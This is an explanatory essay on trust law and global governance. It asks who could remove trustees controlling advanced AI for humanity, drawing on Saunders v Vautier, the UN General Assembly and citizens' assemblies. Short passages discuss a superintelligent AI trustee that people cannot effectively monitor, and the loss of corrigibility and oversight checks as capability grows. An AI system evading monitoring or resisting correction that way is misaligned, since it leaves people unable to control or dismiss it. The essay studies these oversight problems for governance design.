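# Who can remove a trustee that holds advanced AI for all of humanity

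## What it means to hold AI in trust for humanity and to remove the trustee

A trust is a legal arrangement in which one person, the trustee, controls property and must use it for someone else's benefit. Parents use trusts to provide for young children, and donors use them to fund hospitals and schools. Similarly, the trustee in an AI trust is a person or body that controls advanced AI and must use it for the benefit of humanity. This arrangement may be legal or only political. In both cases, a trustee can fail at the task and need to be replaced. The children in a family trust can sometimes replace the trustee themselves once they are grown, but eight billion people cannot, so an AI trust needs someone else who can remove the trustee.

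### The parts of a trust

The settlor sets up the trust and writes its terms. The trustee takes control of the property and must act for the benefit of the beneficiary. If a mother leaves money with a bank for her two sons, she is the settlor, the bank is the trustee and the sons are the beneficiaries. Under the Hague Trusts Convention of 1985, which Britain brought into law through the *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987*, a trust can also serve a stated purpose instead of a beneficiary. The property is in the trustee's name but forms a fund separate from the trustee's own wealth, and the trustee is accountable for managing it.

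Trusts come from English law, but many other legal systems have similar institutions. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental organisation, looked at 42 countries for institutions that might fit the Convention's definition of a trust. HCCH's *Note on the application and interpretation of Article 2* (2026) covers contracts, foundations and waqfs, which are endowments under Islamic law. An AI trust would not have to be created under English or American law.

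A trustee owes duties of loyalty and care. Both appear in the *Uniform Trust Code* (2000), a model statute drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws and since enacted by many American states. Loyalty means running the trust only in the interests of the beneficiaries. If a trustee buys trust property for herself, an affected beneficiary can normally undo the sale, even if the trustee acted honestly and paid a fair price. Care means managing the property prudently, and the trustee must also keep beneficiaries reasonably informed. In a charitable trust, which exists for a public purpose and has no fixed list of beneficiaries, the trustee owes loyalty to the purpose. A trust for all of humanity would resemble a charitable trust more than a family trust.

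These duties would be worth little if nobody could remove a trustee who ignored them. The trustee holds the property and knows most about it, while the beneficiaries bear the losses. A court can order a disloyal trustee to repay money, but the order comes after the harm and helps only where money can repair it. The official comment to the Uniform Trust Code describes a serious failure to inform beneficiaries as a particularly good reason for removal, because beneficiaries cannot protect themselves without information and the trustee may be hiding something worse.

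### Who can remove an ordinary trustee, and what removal is not

Three sorts of people can remove a trustee:

- Beneficiaries can do so in England by directing the trustee in writing to retire, under the provisions on *Appointment and Retirement of Trustees* (2024), if they are all capable adults who together own the whole benefit and the deed names nobody to appoint trustees.
- A court can do so at the request of the settlor, a fellow trustee or certain beneficiaries, or on its own initiative, as in Utah Code's *Removal of trustee* (2025).
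- A person named in the deed can do so if the deed grants that power, and the *Trustee Act 1925* then has rules for appointing a replacement in England.

Removal replaces the trustee but leaves the trust in place, while suspension only stops the trustee from acting for a time. The Illinois General Assembly's *Remedies for breach of trust* lists suspension and removal as separate orders a judge can make. The judge can also forbid a particular act or put a special fiduciary (a temporary manager) in charge of the property. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a judge can make such orders before deciding whether to remove the trustee.

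Termination ends the trust itself, and beneficiaries can occasionally bring it about by acting together. A change of terms keeps the same trustee but alters the rules, for instance by forbidding a type of investment that the deed used to permit. A person who wants to remove a bad trustee should be careful not to ask for termination by mistake, because if an AI trust ended, whoever was left with the system might no longer owe humanity anything.

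### Four senses of holding AI in trust

The most literal way to hold AI in trust is through a trust deed. A company or its founders could transfer controlling shares, computers, or the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) to trustees, whose duties would then be ordinary legal duties. But a trust has to operate under some country's law, normally one the company or founders pick, so even a trust for the whole world would depend on one country's rules.

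A charity or company could instead take on a duty to humanity in its founding documents, and its directors would fill the trustee's role. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, have roughly this kind of arrangement. Anthropic's involves a trust, and OpenAI's involves a foundation. States could also create an international body by treaty and give its officials control of the system.

The last sense is political. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, holds power over another person's interests and must use it on that person's behalf. The law professors Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent argue that public office works the same way. *The Internal Morality of International Law* (Fox-Decent and Criddle, 2018) restates the theory from their book *Fiduciaries of Humanity* that international law lets states hold public power on condition that they use it in the name of, or on behalf of, everyone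 subject to it. The test for a policy is whether it can be understood as something done on behalf of the people it affects. Compulsory health warnings on cigarette packets pass this test, even though they slightly limit free expression. Torture fails because it can't be understood as an act on behalf of the victim.

The theory extends a state's duties beyond its own citizens. Fox-Decent and Criddle argue that because states divide the surface of the earth among themselves, they must help protect refugees, since an exile with nowhere to go would otherwise be trespassing wherever she stood. In that role, states are "fiduciaries of humanity". One could say the same of whoever controls an AI system that affects people everywhere. But this is an extension of the theory, and a company could object that it sells a product and holds no public power. That objection gets weaker as the system becomes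 harder to avoid.

Fox-Decent and Criddle also give a reason to want a removal power over trustees who have done nothing wrong. They draw on the republican principle of non-domination, under which it is wrong to hold arbitrary power over others, even if that power is never used. By that standard, trustees wrong humanity if nobody can check or dismiss them, even while they behave well. The theory provides a standard for judging office-holders, but a drafter still has to decide who applies it and how that person can remove a trustee.

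### The dispute over who should be trustee

There is no agreement on who should control advanced AI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) argues for one or more companies that people and governments around the world can buy shares in, working within rules set by the host government. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) He compares this with an American national project, a jointly run laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN, and a consortium like Intelsat, the satellite organisation whose member states had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. He also considers a project run by the United Nations, which he thinks could be more inclusive than his own proposal, but he doubts that those who now hold power and money would agree to it, or that it could move fast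 enough.

Bostrom objects to a national project partly because the United States has about 4.2% of the world's population, so nationalisation would shut out the other 95.8%. He puts the inequality of such a project at about 0.96 on the Gini scale, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. The gap is small, and the second figure measures who owns shares, not who controls the company. In his illustration, some shares carry 1,000 votes each and could go to founders. He accepts that people in poorer countries would have very little influence per person, but argues that they would have even less under most realistic alternatives.

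Bostrom does not present the company he describes as a trustee for humanity. It could be an ordinary corporation or a public benefit corporation, whose charter sets a public mission alongside profit. It would be an AI trust only if its charter bound it to serve everyone. The choice of trustee matters for removal because some group other than humanity as a whole can already dismiss each candidate's leaders. Shareholders vote on a company's board, a government dismisses the head of a national project, and member states choose who runs a treaty body.

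In all these proposals the trustee is a group of people, but it could also be an AI system. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines this possibility for a superintelligent system with limited governing authority. Rost notes that in fiduciary government the governed need not choose their fiduciary, but they must be able to revoke the arrangement. To do that, they must be able to monitor the trustee, which becomes difficult when the trustee understands them far better than they understand it. Human trustees would have a milder form of the same advantage, because they could use the AI system to draft their legal defence or to find out who had reported them.

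### The nine trustees

In a hypothetical case, nine trustees control the world's most capable AI system, and their terms require them to use it for the benefit of all humanity. A credible report then emerges that five of them are using it for one government.

Under the default rule in the Uniform Trust Code, trustees who cannot agree unanimously may act by majority, so the five can run the trust without the other four. The four are generally not liable for decisions they did not join, but each must take reasonable care to prevent a serious breach by a fellow trustee and to make the others put it right. They may fail. Nobody outside the trust yet knows whether the report is true, and the five might admit the facts but deny that they amount to a breach, claiming for example that a stronger government will keep the whole world safer.

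Who should be able to remove them? Call that person or body the removal holder. Six tests help in comparing the candidates:

- Legal power to act. Some binding text has to give the removal holder authority over these trustees. A body that can only condemn the five cannot remove them.
- Independence. The removal holder should not rely on the trustees, or on the government they allegedly favour, for its money or its members' jobs. Otherwise there is a risk of capture, in which a body uses its power for one party's ends and not for the purpose it was given.
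- Legitimacy in the eyes of those affected. People in rival countries, and in countries with no AI industry at all, need some reason to accept the decision as more than a win for somebody else.
- Access to evidence. The proof probably lies in usage logs, internal messages and the instructions that staff gave the system, most of which the trustees control.
- Speed. A ruling that takes three years may come after the favoured government has everything it wanted.
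- Ability to enforce. If the five refuse to leave, someone has to stop the staff and the machines from obeying them.

A candidate can do well on one test for the same reason that it does badly on another. The four remaining trustees are close to the evidence and can act quickly, but they have worked with the five accused and stand to gain control if they are removed. An assembly of all the world's states might look more legitimate to many people, but it would see far less of what happens inside the organisation.

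Rost also uses six criteria, among them accountability, non-domination and corrigibility (people's ability to correct the system or shut it down). These criteria apply to the governing system, while the tests above apply to whoever can dismiss it, but one of Rost's conclusions is relevant to both. Checks that normally work independently begin to fail together when the governing system is vastly more capable than people, because they all depend on the same capacity for oversight. The tests above similarly depend on access to evidence. Even an independent removal holder will struggle to act quickly, or to persuade anyone that it acted fairly, if it cannot find out what the five did.

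### Missed removal and wrongful removal

A removal holder can fail to remove a bad trustee (a missed removal) or remove a good one (a wrongful removal). If the rules for the nine trustees require signed orders and complete logs before a trustee can be removed, five guilty trustees could stay in office by deleting the logs. If a single credible report is enough, the guilty five would go, but a hostile government could also get five honest trustees removed by framing them. The other four could then carry on alone under the Uniform Trust Code, which doesn't require a vacancy to be filled while a trustee remains in office. For a given body of evidence, lowering the standard of proof reduces missed removals but increases wrongful ones.

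The right standard for removal depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the trustees are guilty, *M* the harm from a missed removal and *W* the harm from a wrongful one. Leaving them in office has an expected harm of *pM*, and removing them has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*W*, so removal is better when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the removal holder should act once guilt is more likely than not. If a missed removal would be nine times as harmful, any chance of guilt above 10% is enough. People will disagree about *M* and *W*. Some will put *M* very high because they fear that one government will gain a permanent hold over the rest, while others will put *W* just as high because they fear a coup against honest trustees.

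Better evidence, such as logs the trustees cannot delete, can reduce both mistakes at once. Suspension also helps because an innocent trustee can return, so a wrongful suspension usually does less harm than a wrongful removal. Whoever can remove trustees can therefore reasonably suspend them on weaker proof and investigate before deciding on removal. With advanced AI, this works only if the suspension is short and the returning trustees can undo anything the interim operator does.

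## Why humanity cannot use the beneficiaries' right to end a trust

Under English law, the beneficiaries of a private trust can end it and take the property, whatever the settlor wanted, if they are all adults and all agree. The same conditions apply to their weaker power to make a trustee retire. Humanity could not meet these conditions, even though it is the most obvious candidate to remove a misbehaving trustee of an AI trust.

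### The rule in Saunders v Vautier

Richard Wright left £2,000 of East India Company stock to trustees for his great-nephew, Daniel Wright Vautier. The trustees were to add the income to the fund until Vautier was 25 and then give him everything. In March 1841 Vautier turned 21, then the age of majority, and he wanted the money at once. Lord Langdale held that he did not have to wait, because someone with an absolute right to a legacy can demand it as soon as he is old enough to give a valid receipt.

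At a later hearing, the parties disputed whether Vautier had any right to the stock before he turned 25. If he had none, the people who were to inherit the rest of Wright's estate might have had a claim to it. Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, read the will as giving Vautier the stock from the start and delaying only the handover. If Vautier had died at 23, the stock would have gone to his own heirs. Since nobody else had an interest in the stock, he did not need anyone else's consent.

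Later courts widened the decision into a general rule. As the legal scholar David Wilde explains in *The nature of Saunders v Vautier applications* (2023), beneficiaries can now override any term of a private trust, or end the trust altogether, on these conditions:

- Everyone with an interest in the property is identifiable, including anyone whose interest depends on a future event.
- They are all adults of sound mind.
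- Together they are entitled to the whole benefit of the property.
- They all agree.

A settlor can't exclude the rule by forbidding its use. In *Stokes v Cheek* (1860), a will directed trustees to buy annuities for several people and barred any of them from taking the cash instead. The judge let them take the cash because they could have sold the annuities the next day.

### Does the power come from ownership?

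Judges and textbooks usually justify the rule by saying that the beneficiaries are the real owners. The settlor has given the property away and can't go on telling its new owners what to do with it.

Wilde objects that courts have let people use the rule when they did not own the trust property. In *Re Bowes* (1896), a will left £5,000 for planting trees on an estate. The owners of the estate preferred the money, and the judge gave it to them, although the will entitled them only to the trees. In a discretionary trust, the trustees choose who receives what, so no possible recipient owns any of the property until chosen. Yet all the possible recipients can together claim the whole fund. Wilde also cites an 1895 decision in which the House of Lords treated the rule as too well established to question but found no clear basis for it.

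This dispute matters for an AI trust because the trust's terms would probably entitle people to benefit from the system without owning it. If the rule depended on ownership, the trustee could reply that a farmer in Kenya does not own the model's weights, just as a patient does not own the hospital. On Wilde's account, a right to have the property used for one's benefit can be enough for the rule to apply.

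Wilde then argues that if the rule is not a right of ownership, courts may refuse to apply it, as they already do to protect other beneficiaries. In *Lloyds Bank v Duker* (1987), a beneficiary wanted his portion of a block of company shares, but the judge ordered the whole block sold and the money divided, because trustees must treat beneficiaries even-handedly. For the same reason, the adults of one country could not count on withdrawing "their" share of an AI system if doing so left everyone else worse off.

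Wilde would also let a court refuse for the applicants' own good in an extreme case, such as an 18-year-old who wants to give an inheritance to a cult. He accepts that most lawyers probably disagree and that no court has yet refused on this ground. If he is right, even if everyone agreed to end the trust, they might have to convince a judge that doing so was not a disastrous mistake.

### The American rule

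American courts give more weight to the settlor's wishes. The leading case, *Claflin v. Claflin*, decided in Massachusetts in 1889, had facts very close to Vautier's. Wilbur Claflin left a third of the residue of his personal estate in trust for his son Adelbert, who was to receive $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the balance at 30. Adelbert collected the first payment and then sued for the rest. Judge Field agreed that nobody else had any interest in the money and that English judges would have let Adelbert have it. But he refused to order payment, because a person may give property away on whatever terms he likes unless those terms break the law or offend public policy.

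Field thought the delay was useful because Adelbert was less likely to spend the money while trustees held it, even though he could still sell his interest and his creditors could take it. The father had not imposed every possible restriction, but that was no reason to ignore those he had imposed.

American law drew from this case the idea of a material purpose, an aim important enough to the settlor that the beneficiaries can't defeat it by agreeing among themselves. Under the Uniform Trust Code, the beneficiaries of an irrevocable private trust can end it if they all consent and a court finds that no material purpose requires it to continue. The main purpose of an AI trust would be to keep the system under a duty to everyone. It is hard to see how a court could find that purpose finished while the system was still running.

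### Ordering the trustee to retire

Even if the beneficiaries could end the trust, they would do better to replace a bad trustee, because ending the trust would distribute the property to them. If the property were a model's weights, that might mean giving a copy to every adult on earth.

English beneficiaries once had no general right to do this. In *Re Brockbank* (1948), the judge held that they could end a trust but could not keep it going and also dictate who the new trustee should be. Section 19 of the *Trusts of Land and Appointment of Trustees Act 1996* gave them the power, described earlier, to direct a trustee in writing to retire. They don't have to show that the trustee did anything wrong. The trustee must sign a deed of retirement if:

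- reasonable arrangements protect the trustee's own rights in connection with the trust;
- at least two trustees, or a trust corporation (a body authorised to act as trustee), will remain; and
- either a replacement is on the way or the remaining trustees consent by deed.

The retiring trustee must then do whatever is necessary to transfer the property to the remaining trustees. Of the nine trustees, the five accused of favouring one government could leave, and the other four would be enough to carry on.

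But section 19 requires the same unanimity among capable adults as *Saunders v Vautier*. Every beneficiary must name the same trustee, and any one of them can cancel the direction by withdrawing in writing before the trustee complies. With billions of signatories, the five would only have to delay until one person withdrew.

The settlor can also exclude the section 19 power, unlike the power to end the trust. A careful drafter of an AI trust would almost certainly nominate someone to appoint new trustees, which would exclude section 19, perhaps unintentionally.

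### Applying the conditions to humanity

No register lists every living person, and any such list would be out of date at once. About 132 million people were born in 2024, roughly four every second, and nearly two died every second, according to StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2024), which uses United Nations estimates. If collecting signatures took a year, there would be well over 100 million new beneficiaries by the end.

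Many of the living are also too young to consent. DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, using United Nations data, puts the world's population at 8.25 billion in October 2025. About 2.41 billion people were under 18 that year, according to the tables in Liu (2024), *How many children under 5 worldwide?*, which leaves about 5.8 billion adults. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, expects children's share of the population, now about 30%, to still be 20% at the end of the century. Some adults, such as those with advanced dementia, cannot consent either.

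Humanity might not be entitled to the whole benefit. If a company runs the system and its investors have a right to part of the profits, the investors have an interest of their own. Investors such as pension funds and other companies would then have to agree to end the trust, as well as every human being.

Unanimity would be practically impossible even if all these problems were solved. If each of *n* adults independently refuses with probability *q*, the chance that nobody refuses is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*nq*) when *q* is small. Even if *q* were one in a billion, which is unrealistically low for any political question, the chance that 5.8 billion adults would all agree is e^(−5.8), or about 0.3%.

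| Chance that a given adult refuses | Expected number of refusals | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8.4 billion | 0.7 | about 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 5.8 | about 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 million | 58 | less than 1 in 10 trillion trillion |

People do not actually decide independently. A government or a church can sway millions of them at once, so the true probability could be higher or lower than the formula gives. But some refusals are predictable, because the beneficiaries of an AI trust are all human beings, including the trustees. Each of the five accused trustees could veto their removal, and so could every official of the government they are accused of helping.

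### Consent on behalf of children and the unborn

A trust can be changed even if some of its beneficiaries are children. Under the Variation of Trusts Act 1958, an English court can consent to a change on behalf of minors, adults without mental capacity, people not yet born and people who cannot yet be identified. The court must normally be satisfied that the change would benefit them.

The judge applies his or her own view of what is beneficial, which may differ from the child's. Wilde describes *Re T's Settlement Trusts* (1964), about a young woman due to receive her money at 21. Shortly before her birthday, her mother asked the court to keep the money in trust because the daughter was alarmingly irresponsible. The judge consented on the daughter's behalf to an arrangement that denied her the money. This may be sensible in a family, but in an AI trust, one country's judge would be deciding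 what was good for 2.4 billion children, nearly all of them foreigners.

The Act also doesn't let a court consent for capable adults, so it can't overcome their refusal. The Uniform Trust Code is more flexible. If all the beneficiaries could have ended the trust by agreeing, a court can approve ending it without unanimity, as long as the interests of those who didn't agree are adequately protected. But the court then makes the decision, which humanity can at most request.

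The unborn raise a different problem from children, who can complain or have their parents complain, and who will be adults within 18 years. Nobody can ask the unborn what they want, and there will always be more of them. The United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. At the 2024 rate of 132 million births a year, about 8 billion people would be born over the next sixty years, nearly as many as are alive now. Their interests may also conflict with those of the living, who might accept a risky use of AI because they would enjoy the gains and leave much of the danger to their descendants.

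A 2019 ruling from Guernsey, a Channel Island with its own trust law, suggests one way the living might act without the unborn. It concerned a trustee's power to add beneficiaries, which is common in what lawyers call Red Cross trusts. In these trusts, a settlor who wants secrecy names a charity as the only beneficiary and lets the trustee add the intended recipients later. In *Rusnano*, the Guernsey Court of Appeal held that the sole existing beneficiary could end a trust despite such a power because, as Mishcon de Reya's *Saunders v Vautier, Rusnano and the recent amendment to Article 43* (2026) explains, someone who might become a beneficiary is not one yet.

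By analogy with *Rusnano*, a deed could name everyone now alive as the beneficiaries and let the trustee add each newborn. But under the Guernsey statute, no beneficiary could be a minor, and all of them would still have to agree. If the deed instead defined the beneficiaries as all human beings, present and future, they probably could not rely on *Rusnano* at all. The statute requires all beneficiaries to be in existence, and future people would belong to the class without anyone deciding to add them.

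The law firm Appleby also raises a moral objection to this solution in *The Saunders v Vautier principle*, arguing that existing beneficiaries can hardly end a trust without permanently harming those who might have joined it later. That objection is much stronger when the people left out are all future generations. Other courts and legislatures have also been unwilling to follow Guernsey. An English judge remarked in 2021, without having to decide the point, that a power to add beneficiaries blocks the rule unless the trustee gives that power up. Mishcon de Reya reports that Jersey, the neighbouring island, has since amended its statute so that beneficiaries can't end a trust if anyone else could still join them.

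### A class too large for a private trust

In English law, a private trust for all of humanity may be void from the start. In the mid-1980s, the West Yorkshire county council, which Parliament was abolishing, tried to put £400,000 in trust for any or all of the county's roughly 2.5 million inhabitants. In *R v District Auditor, ex parte West Yorkshire Metropolitan County Council* (1986), the court accepted that one could tell whether a given person was an inhabitant. But it held that the class was far too wide for a workable trust, and humanity is about 3,300 times larger.

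The council's trust was discretionary, meaning the trustees would choose who benefited. Giving everyone a fixed equal share would not solve the problem, because English law generally requires a complete list of beneficiaries for a trust with fixed shares. A legislature could change these rules for an AI trust, but if a company used an ordinary private deed to set up a trust for all humanity, the trust might be unenforceable.

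The usual way to avoid needing a list of beneficiaries is to make the trust charitable, which also lets a public official enforce it. But all of its purposes must be charitable in law. The West Yorkshire trust could not qualify because one of its aims was to publicise the consequences of abolishing the council. In 1944 the House of Lords struck down a gift for "charitable or benevolent" purposes because something can be benevolent without being charitable. "For the benefit of humanity" carries a similar risk, so it is safer to name recognised purposes, such as relieving poverty or advancing health. Another option is a non-charitable purpose trust. English law rarely allows one, but some offshore jurisdictions do if the deed appoints an enforcer.

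Either form solves the problem of size by removing the beneficiaries' rights. No member of the public is entitled to a charitable trust's property, so even if all 8 billion people agreed, they would have no collective claim to it.

Part of the rule in *Saunders v Vautier* still applies to charities, though people other than those who benefit use it. According to Wilde, in *How far does the rule in Saunders v Vautier apply to charitable trusts?* (2023), a charity that is due to receive property can override a delay that the settlor imposed. The Attorney General, the government's chief legal officer, can probably do so where no particular charity exists to make the request. If the terms of an AI trust required the trustees to save its income for twenty years before spending any on the public, the Attorney General might be able to have it spent sooner.

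But nobody can use the rule to take property out of charitable use or to swap one charitable purpose for another. Wilde defends this limit by arguing that, without it, a left-wing Attorney General could strip charities that seemed elitist, and a right-wing one could strip those that seemed "woke" and use the money to pay down the national debt. An AI trust would face the same danger. A government that could rewrite the trust's purpose would have little need to replace the trustee. Even the part of the rule that does apply only speeds up a benefit and leaves the trustee in office.

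### Locke and the people's power to remove

The political sense of trusteeship offers a way around these technicalities. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke argued that legislators hold their power on trust, and that the people keep a supreme power to remove or change the legislature when it betrays that trust. He wrote that "the people shall be judge" of whether it has done so, because whoever appoints a deputy must keep the power to discard him.

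Locke argued that the majority must be able to bind the rest because it is almost impossible to get everyone's consent. Illness and business keep many people away from any assembly, and those who do come disagree. If humanity could act by majority, neither a few refusals nor the five trustees' votes in their own favour would matter.

However, Locke's majority is a majority within a society that each member has agreed to join. He thought independent states had no such society among themselves and no common judge over them. The people of the world have never agreed to be bound by a global majority. Most of them live in Asia, and many Africans and Europeans would deny that an Asian majority could decide for them who controls advanced AI. A defender of majority rule could answer that the alternative, letting a small minority decide for everyone, is even harder to justify.

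It is also unclear whether humanity appointed the trustee. Locke wrote that when a trustee betrays the trust, the power returns to those who gave it. In his theory the people gave it, but in an AI trust the settlor would probably be a company, its founders or a few governments. Read literally, Locke's rule would return the power to dismiss the trustee to that settlor. One could reply that settlors hold such a system only because the public tolerates it and bears its risks, but this stretches the idea of appointment.

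Even if humanity has the right to dismiss the trustee, Locke gives it no procedure for doing so. When rulers refuse to accept any judge on earth, he says, the people may "appeal to heaven", by which he meant taking up arms. He expected them to do this only after a long series of abuses. Such a response would be far too slow against trustees who could use advanced AI to entrench one government, and a revolt against them might be hopeless. A workable removal clause must specify who can call for a decision, who takes part, how large a majority is needed and who announces the result. Children and the unborn could not take part under any rules, so someone would have to act for them.

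## Letting an assembly speak for humanity

An assembly lets a few hundred people decide for everyone else, so no one has to collect billions of signatures. Three kinds of assembly could vote on removing the trustee of an AI trust: the UN General Assembly, where governments vote; a world parliament of elected politicians, which does not exist yet; and a global citizens' assembly of ordinary people chosen by lottery.

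### The UN General Assembly

The governments of the 193 UN member states appoint delegates to the UN General Assembly. Under Chapter IV of the UN Charter, each state has one vote. Important questions, such as expelling a member state, need two-thirds of the members "present and voting", and other questions need a simple majority. The Charter has no rule for the trustee of an AI system, so a removal clause should specify the majority required.

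Such a vote would have little legal force today. The Assembly ended South Africa's mandate over South West Africa in 1966, but outside internal matters such as the UN's budget, it can mostly only discuss and recommend. A trust deed could give the vote legal effect by providing that trustees lose office once the Assembly votes to remove them. The deed would bind the trustees even though the vote would still be only a recommendation under the Charter.

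The Assembly already has a similar power over the UN Human Rights Council. The 2006 resolution that created the Council lets the Assembly suspend a member for gross and systematic violations of human rights. The Assembly suspended Libya in 2011 and Russia in April 2022, less than a week after photographs of dead civilians emerged from Bucha, Ukraine. According to UN News' *UN General Assembly votes to suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council* (2022), 93 states voted for Russia's suspension, 24 voted against and 58 abstained. The 93 were 79% of the yes and no votes but only 48% of the membership. If 23 of the abstaining states had voted no, the motion would have failed.

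### How few people two-thirds of states can represent

If all 193 UN members vote, a two-thirds majority takes 129 of them. On the 2026 figures in Worldometer's *Population by Country*, the 129 least populous members have 727 million people, or 8.8% of the world's 8.30 billion. They could outvote the other 64, which have 7.53 billion people, or 90.7%. (The remaining 0.5% live in places that are not UN members, such as Taiwan.) Any 65 members could block a removal, and the 65 least populous have 78 million people, about 0.9% of humanity. World Federalist Movement – Canada's *Binding UNGA Decisions Without Charter Amendment* (2017) gives nearly the same figure, 1%.

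Abstentions reduce these numbers further. Only 117 states voted yes or no in 2022, so 78 votes would have been enough to suspend Russia. The 78 smallest members together have about 145 million people, or 1.7% of humanity.

A majority of states can represent a minority of people even in real votes, where states do not divide by size. In 2022, 93 governments voted to suspend Russia from the UN Human Rights Council. The countries that UN News names as opposing the suspension or abstaining, including China, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil, now have about 4.6 billion people in total, so the 93 in favour represented at most 44% of humanity.

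Some governments also have a weak claim to represent their own citizens. In the early 2010s, the Campaign for UN Parliamentary Assembly's *How democratic is the General Assembly of the United Nations?* counted about 77 member states where it was doubtful that elections were sound. About 48% of the world's people lived in those states. Even in a democracy, the delegate answers to the government, and opposition parties have no say.

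One remedy is to weight the votes. *Voting Shares in a Reformed General Assembly* sets a state's weight at the average of its shares of world population, world output and UN membership, which gives India 7.9% of the vote and Honduras about 0.2%. The peace campaigner Richard Hudson proposed another remedy, the *Binding Triad*. A resolution would become binding if two-thirds of states supported it, if those states had most of the world's people, and if it met a test based on contributions to the UN budget. Russia's suspension would have failed the population test. A removal clause could include that test without any change to the UN Charter.

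However, giving each state one vote has an advantage if the trustees are secretly serving a large country. China has about 0.5% of the votes in the General Assembly, but it would have 17% if votes followed population. Small states have reason to fear a government with sole use of advanced AI, and the present rule gives them the most power to stop it.

### A world parliament

Politicians have proposed a chamber to represent the world's people since the 1920s. The current campaign began in 2007, and over 1,800 members of parliament from 138 countries had backed it by December 2025, according to *United Nations Parliamentary Assembly*. The campaign's *The proposal of a UN Parliamentary Assembly* would at first let each state either send members of its national parliament or hold direct elections. Eventually all members would be directly elected. The assembly would be mainly consultative at first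 and might later become a true parliament.

The General Assembly might be able to create the consultative version itself, because the Charter lets it set up subsidiary bodies. But a subsidiary body would probably have no more power over an AI trust than the General Assembly has, so a deed or treaty would also have to give its vote force.

The Global Challenges Foundation's *A Renewed World Organization for the 21st Century* (2018) describes a stronger parliament that could pass binding world laws jointly with the General Assembly. It would have up to 800 seats, with at least two for each country and the rest allocated by population. With 193 countries, 414 seats would depend on population. If these were allocated in strict proportion, India would have about 76 seats in total and Tuvalu two. If each country's delegates voted together, the least populous group of countries with two-thirds of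 the seats (534) would have about 41% of the world's people, compared with 8.8% for a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly.

Existing practice is much more cautious about weighting votes by population. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, gives every member ten votes and adds a few for population. Japan has 20 votes and Liechtenstein has 10, although Japan has about 3,000 times as many people.

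A parliament would not solve the problem of undemocratic states. The campaign replies in *How many seats would go to country X, Y, Z?* that such states could send delegates only from their national parliaments, including opposition factions, and that governments could not appoint them. It also calculates that most delegates would come from democracies. The rule would work best in countries with a weak but real opposition, and would change very little in a one-party state.

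### A citizens' assembly chosen by lot

In June 2021, the organisers of a climate project called the Global Assembly picked 100 random points on the globe, using a NASA map of population density so that crowded places were more likely to be chosen. They then found a community organisation near each point to recruit participants, according to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*. Recruiters knocked on doors and approached people in the street (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). From the people recruited, the organisers selected 100 members who reflected the world's population in age, gender, education and views on climate change.

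The members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, and Global Assembly records that 98 of them finished. Their declaration called for much faster cuts in emissions to keep warming to 1.5°C, support for poorer countries during the transition, and climate lessons in schools. Some members read an interim version at the COP26 climate summit on 1 November. The members approved the final text on 18 December, after the summit ended. The declaration had no legal force, and governments did not have to respond to it.

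The idea won some official support. Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others backed a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, which began in September 2024, according to *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* in Tech Policy Press. Its 105 members discussed food and climate in 14 online sessions between January and March 2026. *The Civic Assembly*, from the Global Citizens' Assembly, links this work to Brazil's effort to give citizens a formal role in UN climate talks. This time the organisers capped the number of members from any one country and required that at least 60 countries be represented.

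No assembly of this kind has yet been held on AI. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) listed five options for involving the world's public, including an independent assembly chosen by lot. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for such involvement, was still working towards an assembly in September 2026. The nearest equivalents are two forums on generative AI that Meta ran in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, cites them as proof that deliberation can work on a large scale. But Meta organised them itself, and it would be unacceptable for whoever controls the AI to organise the assembly that has to judge them.

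### What a sample of 1,000 people can show

The organisers of the Global Assembly hope to draw 1,000 points in future. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of the whole population that holds a given view. The size of the world's population has almost no effect on this margin. If *p* is one half, the margin is 9.8 percentage points for 100 people and 3.1 for 1,000.

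These margins matter most when opinion is close. Suppose 48% of humanity wants the trustees removed. An assembly of 1,000 would still have a majority for removal about one time in ten by chance, and an assembly of 100 about three times in ten. Requiring two-thirds for removal nearly eliminates this problem. If humanity were evenly split, even an assembly of 100 would reach that threshold less than once in a thousand draws.

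However, the formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to be picked and that everyone picked takes part. People who can spare 68 hours for online meetings may differ from those who can't, and local recruiters may favour people they already know. Matching the members to the population by age or education only partly corrects these errors, and making the assembly larger would not correct them.

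The margin of error also applies to what members thought when they arrived. They then hear evidence and may change their minds, so their final vote estimates what humanity would think after the same discussions. Defenders consider this better than an opinion poll. Critics can reply that nobody outside the assembly had those discussions or authorised the members to decide. Statistics can show that the lottery was fair, but people still have to agree that a fair lottery is a good way to choose who removes a trustee.

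### Equality, bribery and control of the question

The best argument for assemblies is that they can give people equal standing without giving any one party control. If a lottery weighted by population chose 1,000 members, a billionaire would have the same chance of a seat as a farmer, and about 178 members would come from India, 170 from China and 42 from the United States.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang want AI developers to slow down together. They think each developer and country will do so only if a credible witness can confirm that the others are keeping their word. Because evaluators working for the AI companies cannot reassure a rival government, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments. A decision to remove the trustees needs the same credibility, since rivals will suspect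 that whoever removes them wants to take their place.

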